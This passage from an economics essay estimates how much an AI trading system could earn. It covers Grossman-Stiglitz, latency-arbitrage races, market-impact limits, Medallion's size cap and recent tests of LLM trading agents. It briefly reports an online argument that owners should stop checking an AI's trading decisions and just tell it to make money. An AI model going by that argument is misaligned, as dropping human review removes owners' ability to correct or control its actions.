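3. Traders who don't pay can look at the price and work out some of the news for free. They can't work out all of it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that there is little for sale.
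4. As more traders pay, the price gives away more of the news, and there are fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders keep joining the informed group until the advantage of being in it is worth only what it costs.
5. Now remove the random changes in supply, so that the price gives away all of the news. Each trader who paid could have saved the money and done just as well, so they all stop paying.
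6. If nobody pays, the price contains no news. As long as c is low enough, the first trader to pay would then make a profit, so this situation can't last either.

A market in which information is costly therefore can't settle at prices that fully reflect it. Some mispricing has to remain, and it pays for the research. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove this for markets in general, but they solved one version of the model exactly. When some traders pay and others don't, that version settles where

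Var(return | price) / Var(return | news) = e^(2ac)

Var stands for variance, a measure of uncertainty. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty left for someone who sees only the price, and the bottom is the uncertainty left for someone who has paid for the news. The letter a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so uninformed traders face about 10.5 per cent more variance than informed ones, and this gap shrinks as c falls.

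The model implies that if AI makes research cheaper for everyone, prices will become more accurate and informed trading will earn less. A single trader with lower research costs than the rest would do better. The others need enough mispricing to cover their research costs, so this trader can earn the same trading profit and keep the difference in costs as a rent, at least until its orders are large enough to move the price.

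Grossman and Stiglitz say they have not shown whether the information benefits society. Their argument makes it hard to object to all trading profit, because prices would not be useful without some. But traders in their model would pay as readily for news an hour before it becomes public as for news that comes in time to change what farmers plant, and Hirshleifer's objection to the first kind still applies.

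### Where excess returns come from

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows that investors can't all beat the market. A passive investor holds every security in the market in proportion to its total value. Everyone else is an active investor. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 and gains 8 per cent, or $80. Passive investors own $400 of it, so they gain 8 per cent, or $32. The remaining $48 goes to active investors, who own the other $600, so as a group they also gain 8 per cent.

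Before costs, the average active dollar earns the same as the average passive dollar. After costs it earns less, because active investors pay more for research and trading. Some active investors can still beat the market, but their excess return comes out of what other active investors earn. If one with $100 gains 20 per cent, the others share the remaining $28 on their $500, a return of 5.6 per cent. The same would be true of an AI trader's excess return. The market's 8 per cent return, by contrast, can come from companies producing more.

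Hirshleifer suggests why people keep playing a game they can't all win. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners are each sure their own horse will win and expect to make $90 by betting on it. None of them would pay for the race alone, but together they will. Traders with competing prediction models may be in the same position.

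In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) objects to Sharpe's assumption that the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, so passive investors have to trade to keep their proportions right, and active investors can profit from those trades. New listings in the United States made up about 1.2 per cent of the market's value a year between 1926 and 2015. Companies have typically sold such shares at 10 to 20 per cent below the price they reached once public trading began. If the discount averaged 15 per cent, active investors who bought at the lower price could have gained about 18 basis points a year over passive investors who bought later.

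That gain is small, and it is still a transfer from one group of investors to another. Pedersen's more important point is that production depends on new companies raising money, and someone has to work out which of them deserve it. If every investor bought a fixed share of every new company at whatever price it asked, almost anyone could sell shares in a worthless business. Investors would eventually lose confidence and stop buying, and good companies would be unable to raise money. Pedersen works for AQR, a firm that manages investments actively, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. It shows that some active investors are useful, though the right number could be much lower than it is now. Pedersen accepts that markets may not need as much trading as they have.

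### What GDP counts

GDP measures what an economy produces in a given period. When an existing asset rises in price, nobody has produced anything, so national accountants class the increase as a holding gain and leave it out. The wheat trader's $600,000 is one such gain. Accountants do count financial services, because a customer is paying someone to do a job, so if her broker charged $5,000 to arrange the sale, that fee would be included.

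Dealers often charge through the spread instead of a fee, and accountants also treat the spread as payment for a service. A market maker who buys a share at $9.98 and sells it at $10.02 has provided a service worth four cents. If the price of a share she still holds rises to $15, she is richer but has produced nothing more.

This keeps most trading gains out of GDP, but it doesn't separate useful finance from useless. Accountants value a service at what people pay for it. If households pay fund managers $100 million in fees, that adds $100 million to consumption, even if the managers do no better than the market before costs. If the wheat trader builds her own satellites to get harvest news an hour early, the construction counts as investment and raises GDP.

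### What people pay for finance

Thomas Philippon (2015), in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, estimates the unit cost of finance, which is roughly the industry's yearly income divided by the assets it handles for other people, such as loans, shares and deposits. He puts it at 1.5 to 2 per cent a year in the United States over 130 years. Finance's share of GDP was high in the 1920s, low in the 1960s and high again after 1980, and he finds that this was mostly because the quantity of assets changed.

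Computers didn't make finance cheaper, even though finance consists largely of processing information. Philippon (2011), a preliminary draft of the same work, suggests that an increase in trading whose social value is hard to assess may have cancelled out the savings from information technology. One would expect this if traders used better computers mainly to compete with one another.

But the cost could also have stayed constant because the industry provides better services than it used to, or because its customers now cost more to serve. A thousand small loans to poorer households take more work than one large loan to a rich one. Philippon (2012), a later version, finds that adjusting for the quality of borrowers makes an important difference to the measurements.

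Glode and Ordoñez cite Greenwood and Scharfstein (2013), who observed that the financial sector had gradually become more important to the economy, and argue that some of the activities that grew match their own description of taking. They also cite Luigi Zingales's 2015 presidential address to the American Finance Association, in which he called for a better understanding of whether finance uses resources well. This work undermines the assumption that finance must be contributing more because it earns more, but none of it measures how much of the industry's income comes from taking. Philippon's figures predate AI agents, so they can't show whether AI will finally bring the cost down or add to the trading.

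### Whether prices could detach from fundamentals

The case for trading assumes that prices stay connected to fundamentals, meaning what companies own and are likely to earn. Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* that AI could weaken this connection. Simonian wrote the report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

One of Simonian's mechanisms is data mining, or searching large amounts of data for patterns. Large language models can test thousands of possible trading signals at almost no cost. If an investor tests 10,000 worthless signals and accepts any that would appear by chance only 5 per cent of the time, about 500 will pass. When many investors find the same false pattern and trade on it, their trades move the price and make the pattern look real for a while. Simonian's version of the Grossman-Stiglitz argument is that AI removes the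 cost of finding signals but not of checking them, so some prices may become less accurate. The figure of 500 assumes that the investor doesn't adjust for the number of tests. If the investor divided the 5 per cent threshold by 10,000, a standard correction, they would expect to accept fewer than one false signal, but they would also miss many weak but real ones.

In Simonian's more extreme scenario, AI systems trade only on predictions of what other AI systems will do. A drug company's shares might then move because one system has detected that another usually overestimates the industry, regardless of the company's drug trial results. Share prices could end up with no connection to how companies perform.

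Simonian calls this a hypothetical future state, and the evidence for it is conceptual. The charts show simulations with assumed numbers, and the one on market fragility measures time in arbitrary units. Simonian also mentions the volatile markets that followed tariff announcements in early 2025, but tariffs affect company earnings, so a sharp reaction to them doesn't by itself show that prices have stopped tracking earnings.

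Simonian also concedes that the gap would have limits. The further a price moves from what a company is worth, the more a trader can make by betting against it, and sooner or later the company pays its owners, gets bought or closes down. Prices are therefore unlikely to lose all connection to company value permanently. A temporary gap could still do damage, because a company with badly overpriced shares can raise money for projects that should never go ahead. It could also be very profitable for a system that understood the other traders better than they understood the companies.

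### What a financial gain can buy

The wheat trader's $600,000 is a claim that she can use only by exchanging it for things other people have made or work they agree to do. The same would be true of an AI system that earned a trillion dollars. The money would let it outbid other buyers for computers, but the world would have no more computers until someone built them, and a sudden rush to buy would push up their price. If the system's trading had damaged the companies that make computers, its money would buy less. Even so, a trillion dollars is less than 1 per cent of the more than $100 trillion worth of goods and services the world produces each year, and it would be enough to pay ten million people $100,000 each.

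A claim also has value only if other people honour it. If the wheat trader buys for later delivery and the sellers go bankrupt when the price rises, she gets only what a court can recover from them. An exchange can cancel trades it considers improper, a bank can freeze an account, and a government can refuse to repay its bonds. Larger winnings also give the losers a stronger incentive to find a reason not to pay.

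## High-frequency trading: what speed earns and who pays

The wheat trader profited from private news that she had an hour before anyone else. High-frequency traders compete over microseconds (millionths of a second), and much of the news they act on is public. **Latency arbitrage** is profiting from public information by reacting slightly before others can update their quotes. Economists have measured it better than most ways of making money in markets, so it is a good case for estimating how much an AI system could earn by being fast.

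### One race

Suppose the shares in the order book from the first section belong to a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and that they trade on an exchange in New Jersey. Futures on the same index, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, trade in Chicago. A market maker is offering 100 shares of the fund at $10.02 when a burst of buying in Chicago pushes up the futures price. Anyone who sees both prices can work out that a share of the fund is now worth about $10.10. (A real move would usually be much smaller.)

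1. Trading firms send the new futures price east by microwave, because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre. Light takes about 3,940 microseconds to make the trip, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), and no signal can beat that.
2. The firms' computers, which sit in the same building as the exchange's, receive the price. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel her offer at $10.02. Several other firms' computers send orders to buy at that price.
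3. The exchange puts the messages in a queue and deals with them one at a time.
4. If the market maker's message is first, she withdraws her offer and the others get notices of failure. If a rival's message is first, the rival pays $10.02 for shares worth $10.10 and gains $8, and the market maker gets a notice that she was too late.

Traders call the rival's move sniping. Similar races happen wherever two prices normally move together, such as the prices of a government bond and its futures, or of the same American share on the many venues where it trades.

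### Why public news still pays

In older theories of the bid-ask spread, a market maker loses money when she trades with someone who has private information. In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that she also loses when everyone learns the same thing at the same moment. This happens because exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one by one, so somebody is always first. Suppose the market maker and four rivals have identical equipment and see the news at the same instant. She sends a message to cancel her quote, and each rival sends an order to buy at her old price. One of the rivals' orders is processed first four times out of five, and she loses money on the trade.

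She has to recover those losses from investors, through the spread. Suppose there are N equally fast firms, of which one quotes prices and the rest snipe. Let h be half the spread, which is what an investor pays to trade immediately. Investors arrive I times an hour, and public news moves the share's value by an amount J, larger than h, M times an hour. Per share, the hourly earnings are:

Quoting: I · h − M · (J − h) · (N − 1)/N

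Sniping: M · (J − h)/N

If quoting paid better, some of the snipers would start to quote and would undercut the spread. If sniping paid better, the market maker would stop quoting until the spread widened. The spread therefore settles where the two are equal, which happens when

I · h = M · (J − h)

The number of firms has dropped out. Investors pay exactly what the races are worth, however many firms compete in them.

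Suppose that 60 investors an hour each trade 100 shares, and that news moves the share's value by 10 cents 15 times an hour. Then 60h = 15(10 − h), so the half-spread h is 2 cents, which gives the order book's quotes of $9.98 and $10.02. Investors pay $120 an hour in total. The 15 races are worth $8 each, which also comes to $120. With five firms, the market maker collects $120, loses four fifths of it to snipers and keeps $24. Each sniper wins a fifth of the races and also makes $24.

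In the first section, a market maker could charge four cents because a rule kept her rivals out. Here anyone can quote, and she has no other costs, yet competition doesn't bring the spread below four cents. The fuller version of the model includes news of different sizes and private information. It replaces J − h with the average loss from a piece of news, and adds to M the rate at which private news arrives.

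The firms also have to pay for their speed. If that costs each of them $24 an hour, all five break even, and the investors' $120 goes on microwave links and engineers. If it costs $12, there is room for ten firms. Either way, competition uses up the whole rent, as it did with Krueger's import licences. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If all five firms halved their reaction times, each would still win a fifth of the races, but a firm that didn't upgrade would win none.

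Cramton and colleagues found this pattern in trading between S&P 500 futures and the largest fund that tracks the index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated that this arbitrage alone was worth about $75 million a year. By contrast, *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) looked at a different kind of arbitrage on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and found that the profit from each trade fell as the time between its two steps shrank from 70–80 thousandths of a second to under 10. The paper suggests that greater competition caused the fall in profit.

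### The London evidence

Ordinary order-book data include the trade that won a race but not the attempts that failed, so researchers couldn't tell a race from any other trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include notices of failed attempts. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to get every message about shares in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

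They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second message arrived too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to react. The longest gap they allowed between the two messages therefore varied with the exchange's speed, averaging about 200 microseconds and never exceeding 500.

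The study found 537 races a day in the average share from the FTSE 100, which covers the 100 largest companies. That is about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come this close together only one to four times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for 22 per cent of its trading by value. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived first lost because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

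The average race was worth about £2. Many were worth nothing, and 29 per cent had lost money ten seconds later. Sniping is therefore a good bet, but it doesn't make a profit every time.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also sent most of the losing messages, which fits the model, in which a few equally fast firms take turns winning. Snipers beat cancellations about nine times out of ten. Four of the six firms mostly sniped, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they supplied. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the volume traded. Speed gave little protection to firms that were quoting. When someone traded against their quotes in a race, the top six lost about 1.7 basis points of the trade's value on average, against 1.9 for everyone else.

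Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading. They were 0.53 basis points of trading outside the races, which is closer to what other investors pay, or 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points to trade immediately, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by about 17 per cent. They conclude that households saving for retirement needn't worry about the cost of the races, but that it matters to large investors. At 0.53 basis points, a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares pays about £53,000.

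These figures depend heavily on what counts as the same moment:

| Two or more participants within | Share of trading in races | Race profits, as a share of all trading | Fall in the cost of trading if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| Main definition (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
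| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

The longer windows include slower firms that are still racing, but also some traders who may have been reacting to something else. None of the definitions covers a race in which the losers saw they were too late and didn't send a message.

### From London to the world

Daily race profits in London rose almost in proportion to the value of trading. Aquilina and colleagues therefore multiplied their 0.42 basis points by the value of trading in Britain and worldwide. This gives about £60 million a year for Britain and $4.8 billion, widely quoted as $5 billion, for the world's stock exchanges in 2018. The narrowest and widest definitions in the table give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, their main estimates are $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

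The calculation assumes that a dollar of trading produces as much race profit in New York or Shanghai as it did in London in the autumn of 2015. It could easily produce more in the United States, where each share trades on many venues and a price can be out of date on any of them. Some of the trading totals include opening and closing auctions, which the London measurements left out, and this pushes the estimate too high. The totals also omit futures, currencies, options and bonds, which pushes it too low, as does the omission of dark pools, private trading venues that don't display their orders and often copy their prices from public exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of the dark-pool trades made at out-of-date prices. The sums there may be small, since an earlier study cited by Aquilina and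 colleagues put the potential profit in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

Researchers were still relying on the London figures in 2026. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading in Chicago, found orders arriving within microseconds of one another. It names races as the leading explanation but couldn't confirm this because the exchange's public data leave out failed orders. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) repeats the $5 billion estimate and provides the figures needed for a rough update. About $1.1 trillion of US shares traded each day in 2025, half of it on exchanges. At the 2015 rate of 0.42 basis points, races on exchanges would be worth about $5.8 billion over 250 trading days, compared with $2.8 billion for the three large American exchange groups in the 2018 estimate. If trading in the rest of the world grew as quickly,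 races would now be worth about $10 billion a year globally. These updated figures depend on the 2015 rate still applying.

The trading firms pay part of this to exchanges for fast data and for space beside the exchanges' computers. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites this income to explain why exchanges haven't switched to frequent batch auctions, which would collect orders over a short interval and process them together.

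### What investors gain from automated trading

Fast computers can be used for sniping, but they should also let market makers offer smaller spreads. When the New York Stock Exchange began sending out updated quotes automatically in 2003, it made the change in stages. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) tested the effect on spreads by comparing shares that already had automatic quotes with shares that didn't. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, they found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative.

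Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) used Nasdaq records that identify trades by high-frequency firms. Overall, these firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which brought prices closer to what shares were worth. But the firms were only a few seconds ahead of the market. Hirshleifer's objection to the wheat trader's last-hour purchase applies here too, since an accurate share price a few seconds sooner doesn't help managers make better decisions.

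Evidence from the opposite direction comes from Canada, where regulators began in 2012 to charge trading firms according to how many messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2018) found that fast traders then sent fewer messages and bid-ask spreads rose. A market maker has to keep updating her quotes, while a sniper can wait and send an order only when a quote is out of date, so a charge on messages is likely to burden market makers more. The episode is good evidence that investors benefit from fast market makers, but it doesn't show that they would be worse off without snipers.

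The dates also help to separate the effects of automation from those of the speed race. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. Firms still measured their speed in thousandths of a second around 2011 and moved to millionths later. The two sets of findings are compatible. Investors pay less to trade than they did when people handled their orders, but, if the London estimate is right, about a fifth more than they would without the races.

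### What trading firms earn in total

Citadel Securities, an American market maker, had net trading revenue of more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). This was already more than in all of 2025, its previous record year. Hudson River Trading's revenue rose by 74 per cent over the same period, according to Davies (2026) in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, and was above $21 billion, according to a Bloomberg headline. Davies expected the year to have been good for Jane Street, another large trading firm, as well.

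Two firms took in more than $36 billion in nine months, and most of that can't have come from latency arbitrage in shares. The rough update above puts such arbitrage at about $10 billion a year for all firms worldwide combined, and even the widest definition of a race would raise that only to about $18 billion. Races in options, futures and currencies would add to the total, but nobody has measured them well enough to say by how much.

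Davies has a simpler explanation for the record revenues, which is that prices in 2026 swung up and down without moving far in either direction. A market maker buys from investors who are rushing to sell and sells to them when they rush back in, so she makes money each time they change their minds. She does badly when markets are quiet, because there is little trading, and when prices move a long way in one direction, because she is left holding shares that other investors wanted to sell. She earns this kind of income largely for taking the risk that shares may fall in value while she holds them, often for much longer than a race lasts.

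Revenue also varies a great deal. Citadel Securities took in $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which implies an average of about $5.8 billion per quarter in the first half of the year. The firm has to pay its costs out of its revenue, including staff pay, which averaged more than $2 million per person in 2025.

Funds that trade on mathematical forecasts had a poor 2026, though they hire from the same pool of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists as high-frequency trading firms. Similar talent earned very different amounts in the two businesses, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting an AI system's income from its ability alone.

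### What greater intelligence could add

To win these races, an AI system would have to be faster than its rivals. Baron, Brogaard, Hagströmer and Kirilenko (2019) studied high-frequency trading firms in Sweden and found that the faster ones earned significantly more. Earnings depended on a firm's speed rank rather than its absolute speed, and firms that overtook their competitors by upgrading their equipment earned more afterwards.

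High-frequency traders have little time left to save. Of the 29 microseconds that the fastest London traders needed in 2015, Aquilina and colleagues attribute about 17 to the firm's own reaction and the rest to a difference between two data feeds. Firms have since moved some of their trading rules from software into hardware and now measure time in billionths of a second, which leaves no time for complex reasoning. A large language model typically takes several thousandths of a second to produce one word, hundreds of times as long as the margin in a race won by 10 microseconds.

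Intelligence can still help before the race starts. A capable system could design better chips, find shorter routes for microwave links, or learn which price moves are likely to reverse, and so lose money in fewer than 29 per cent of its races. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be firms' most important expense in the race, and AI could do some of their work for less. If every firm had access to such AI, the model implies that more firms would enter and each would earn less, while investors would still pay the same $120 an hour.

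If only one system had such an advantage, it might win every race. Its rivals would give up sniping, and slower firms would supply the quotes. Those firms would need the same four-cent spread to break even, because they would collect $120 an hour from investors and lose $120 to the sniper. The sniper would keep the whole $120, several times what any one firm gets when five compete, but it couldn't earn more by becoming faster still. For shares worldwide, the equivalent is the $5 billion to $10 billion a year that all the firms now compete for. At that rate, the winner would need at least a century to accumulate the trillion dollars considered in the previous section, unless it also earned a return by investing the money.

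To get that far, the system would need more than good software. It would also need exchange membership or a broker that has it, space in the exchanges' data centres, and antenna sites in many countries. Existing firms hold many of the best locations, and they would notice within days if they stopped winning.

A more intelligent trader would probably do better to look for information nobody else is watching. If it could tell several seconds before its rivals that a share was about to rise, it wouldn't have to race them. Its profit would depend on how well it could predict prices and how much it could buy before its own orders raised them.

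## How much a better trader could earn

Suppose an AI system works out that a share trading at $10 is worth $12. If it could buy any number of shares at $10, the only limit on its profit would be its money. But its buying raises the price, partly because other traders take it as a sign that the buyer knows something they don't.

### How an order gives the news away

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this effect. One trader knows what a share is worth. Others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only their combined order and sets the price at her best estimate of the share's value. She can't tell who is behind a large purchase, so she raises the price in case it is the informed trader.

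Let v be the uncertainty about the share's value and u the typical size of the uninformed orders, both measured as standard deviations. Each share of net buying then raises the price by v/(2u), and the informed trader's average profit is uv/2.

If v is $2 and u is 10,000 shares, every 1,000 shares of net buying adds 10 cents to the price. A system that knows a $10 share is worth $12 earns the most by buying 10,000 shares. That pushes the price to $11 on average, so the system makes $1 a share, or $10,000. If it bought 20,000 shares, it would push the price to $12 and make nothing. If it bought 30,000, it would pay $13 for each and lose $30,000. Neither formula includes the system's wealth, so a system with a billion dollars would place the same order as one with $110,000.

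Kyle finds that an informed trader who can spread purchases over the whole period before the news comes out makes twice as much on average as one who has to buy all at once. By the end of that period, the price reflects everything the trader knew.

### The best size for a trade

In Kyle's model, doubling an order doubles its effect on the price. Studies of real orders find that price impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as much. A square root is a power of 0.5, but *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren and colleagues, 2005) found a power closer to 0.6 in a large set of American share orders.

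Let Q be the value of an order, V the value of a normal day's trading in the share, and σ the share's daily volatility, meaning the typical size of its daily price moves. The average cost of the order, as a fraction of its value, is then about σ√(Q/V). Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a test of AI traders that comes up again below, includes this term in its trading costs. If a trader predicts a gain of α before costs, the profit is

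Q · (α − σ√(Q/V))

A larger order earns α on more money but pays a higher cost on every dollar. Profit is greatest where α = 1.5σ√(Q/V), which gives

Q = V · (α/1.5σ)²

At that size, costs take two thirds of the predicted gain and the trader keeps Qα/3.

If a share has a volatility of 2 per cent and $1 billion of trading a day, a system that correctly predicts a 1 per cent gain should buy $111 million of it and will earn about $370,000. The table shows how these amounts change with the forecast. The last column applies the same calculation over 250 trading days to all American share trading, which was worth about $1.1 trillion a day in 2025.

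| Predicted gain | Best order | Profit on the order | Yearly profit with such a forecast for every US share, every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 | $0.1 billion |
| 0.5% | $28 million | $46,000 | $13 billion |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $102 billion |
| 2% | $444 million | $3 million | $815 billion |

When the predicted gain doubles, the best order is four times as large and each dollar of it earns twice as much, so profit is eight times as high. A forecast ten times better earns a thousand times as much. This supports the first premise, because a system with only somewhat better forecasts than its rivals could earn far more than they do.

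The bottom of the table is much less reliable than the top, because researchers have mostly measured the square-root rule on orders that make up a modest part of a day's trading. At a predicted gain of 2 per cent, the best order is 44 per cent of the day's trading, and at 3 per cent it is the whole day's trading. The table also leaves out the cost of selling. If the system had to pay as much to sell as to buy, its best order and its profit would both fall to a quarter of the figures shown. A 1 per cent forecast is extraordinarily good for a share that typically moves 2 per cent a day. If daily moves follow a bell curve, a system with forecasts that good for every share would predict the direction correctly about 72 per cent of the time. Even then, it would need about ten years to make a trillion dollars from American shares.

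### Why the best fund stays small

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) explain that when investors notice a good trader, they keep adding money until they no longer expect to beat the market. Suppose a fund manager can beat the market by 6 per cent before costs and charges a fee of 1 per cent, but every $1 billion in the fund adds one percentage point to its trading costs. The fund grows to $5 billion, at which point trading costs of 5 per cent and the 1 per cent fee cancel out the manager's advantage. The clients then do no better than the market, while the manager collects $50 million in fees.

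The fund would make more in total if it stopped growing at $3 billion, so a manager who owned all the money would stop there. Costs would take three percentage points and leave a gain of 3 per cent, or $90 million.

The Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, works much like this. James Simons, whose income Tyler cited as evidence of what a machine could earn, founded the firm. Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results, but the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund gained an average of 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and 39 per cent after fees. Its trading profits totalled more than $100 billion. The firm has kept the fund to around $10 billion by paying out profits, and almost all the money in it belongs to Renaissance's own staff.

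At 66 per cent a year, money doubles about every 16 months. Turning $10,000 into $1 trillion takes 26.6 doublings, or about 36 years, if nothing limits the size of the fund. With Medallion's limit of $10 billion, the system would reach that size after 27 years and then make $6.6 billion a year. Earning the other $990 billion would take another 150 years. That would fall to 33 years if the system put its payouts into an index fund that gained 8 per cent a year, but more than three quarters of the $990 billion would then come from the index fund.

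On the table's assumptions, a forecast of about 0.4 per cent for every American share would also earn $6.6 billion a year, though Medallion trades many other things. A better system might find strategies that work with more money. Renaissance has tried to do this with the larger funds it runs for outside clients. These funds hold their investments for longer, and the best known lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, when Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent.

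### Who would trade with it

Every trade needs somebody on the other side. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $9 or $11, and one order in ten comes from an AI system that knows which it is. To break even, a market maker has to sell at $10.10 and buy at $9.90. If half of all orders come from the system, she has to sell at $10.50 and buy at $9.50. People who trade only because they need cash won't accept such prices. As they leave, more of the remaining orders come from the system, and the gap between the two prices widens again.

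Akerlof (1970) described the same process for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that private information alone may produce no trade. If people started with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that suits them for other reasons, an owner can only take an offer to buy as a sign that the buyer knows something good, and so refuses to sell.

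Real markets survive because people have other reasons to trade. Pension funds invest new contributions every month, companies protect themselves against changes in exchange rates, and plenty of investors wrongly believe they are the informed ones. Exchanges are largely anonymous, and a system could divide its orders among many brokers. Medallion has made money for decades from people who mostly didn't know they were trading with it. Anonymity helps most when a trader accounts for a small part of the market. If a system accounted for a tenth of all trading or more, as in the lower half of the table, market makers would notice their losses and widen the spread even if they never found out who was responsible.

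### Being right too early

A trader can also run out of money before the price corrects. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how. Suppose a share worth $10 trades at $8. A fund with $100 million from its clients borrows another $200 million and buys $300 million of the shares. The price then falls to $6. The shares are now worth $225 million and the fund still owes $200 million, so its clients have lost three quarters of their money. The shares are an even better buy at $6 than at $8, but the clients and lenders want their money back, so the fund has to sell.

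An AI system that traded only its own money would have no clients to lose, and if it didn't borrow, nobody could force it to sell. But without borrowing it could buy only a third as much, and it might wait a long time. If the price took five years to get from $8 to $10, the system would earn less than 5 per cent a year, and it could have earned more in an index fund. A system that started with $10,000 and wanted to grow quickly would have a strong reason to borrow, so it would risk a forced sale when it had the least money.

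### Competing with similar systems

The calculations so far assume that nobody else has the forecast. Suppose ten systems make the same 1 per cent prediction about the share in the worked example, and each buys the $111 million that would maximize its profit if it traded alone. Together they buy more than the share's normal daily trading volume. Under the square-root rule, their average cost is 2.1 per cent, so each loses about $1.2 million even though the forecast is correct.

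Copies of one model may well behave like this. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines thousands of AI agents that all ran the same Qwen model and traded cryptocurrencies for their owners. On one day in March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. Professional firms are also building their own systems. According to the CFA Institute, the hedge fund company Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it was using AlphaGPT, an AI agent that comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, each trader makes less profit when research becomes cheaper for everyone.

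*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulates a market with several AI traders that learn by trial and error. Each trader divides its money between a safe asset and one of ten American shares. The share's price depends on facts about the company, such as its profitability, and on hidden demand from other investors, which tends to drift back to normal. A trader that can infer from the price that hidden demand is temporarily low can buy the share cheaply.

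The AI traders learned to do this without any prior knowledge of how the market worked. They also learned to invest a smaller share of their money as they got richer, because larger orders moved the price against them. But when many of them traded together, they earned less than traders with a perfect understanding of the market would have. Each trader's experiments moved prices at random, and the others couldn't separate this noise from useful information. They also reduced the share they invested by too little as they got richer. A test on past prices would miss both problems, because past prices don't react to new orders.

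The same issue came up in an online discussion of superintelligence. One participant doubted that a general AI could predict financial markets, and added that if it could, people using the same algorithms would take away much of its advantage. Another replied that people can't compete with programs that trade in thousandths of a second, and that such programs will take over slower decisions too as they become more intelligent. This participant argued that an owner who checked each decision would fall behind, and would end up just telling the system to make money.

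That reply deals with human rivals, but a general AI would mostly compete with other people's programs. It could write specialised programs too, but to earn more than its rivals, it would need to write better ones than they write with their own AI systems.

### How AI agents trade now

Since 2025, several groups have given language models real or simulated money to trade. The best-known tests are the two Alpha Arena contests run by the startup Nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the rules and results, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report on the second contest. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) gave each of its models $100,000 to trade. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) summarises an earlier test, StockBench. Barton and colleagues' agents come from DX Terminal Pro and DXAP, two services that let people set up a trading agent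 and give it instructions.

| Test | Length | What the models traded | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 4 months | Large US shares | Buying and holding | Most models did worse |
| Alpha Arena 1 | 17 days, Oct–Nov 2025 | Cryptocurrency futures, real money | Nothing | 2 of 6 models made money |
| Alpha Arena 2 | 2 weeks, Nov–Dec 2025 | Tokens tracking US technology shares, real money | Nothing | 6 of 32 accounts made money |
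| HKU | 6 weeks | Currencies, metals and a US share index | Nothing | Best model gained nearly 10%, GPT about broke even |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days, Feb–Mar 2026 | 12 small cryptocurrencies, real money, 2.3% fee per trade | Nothing | 16% of 3,505 accounts made money |
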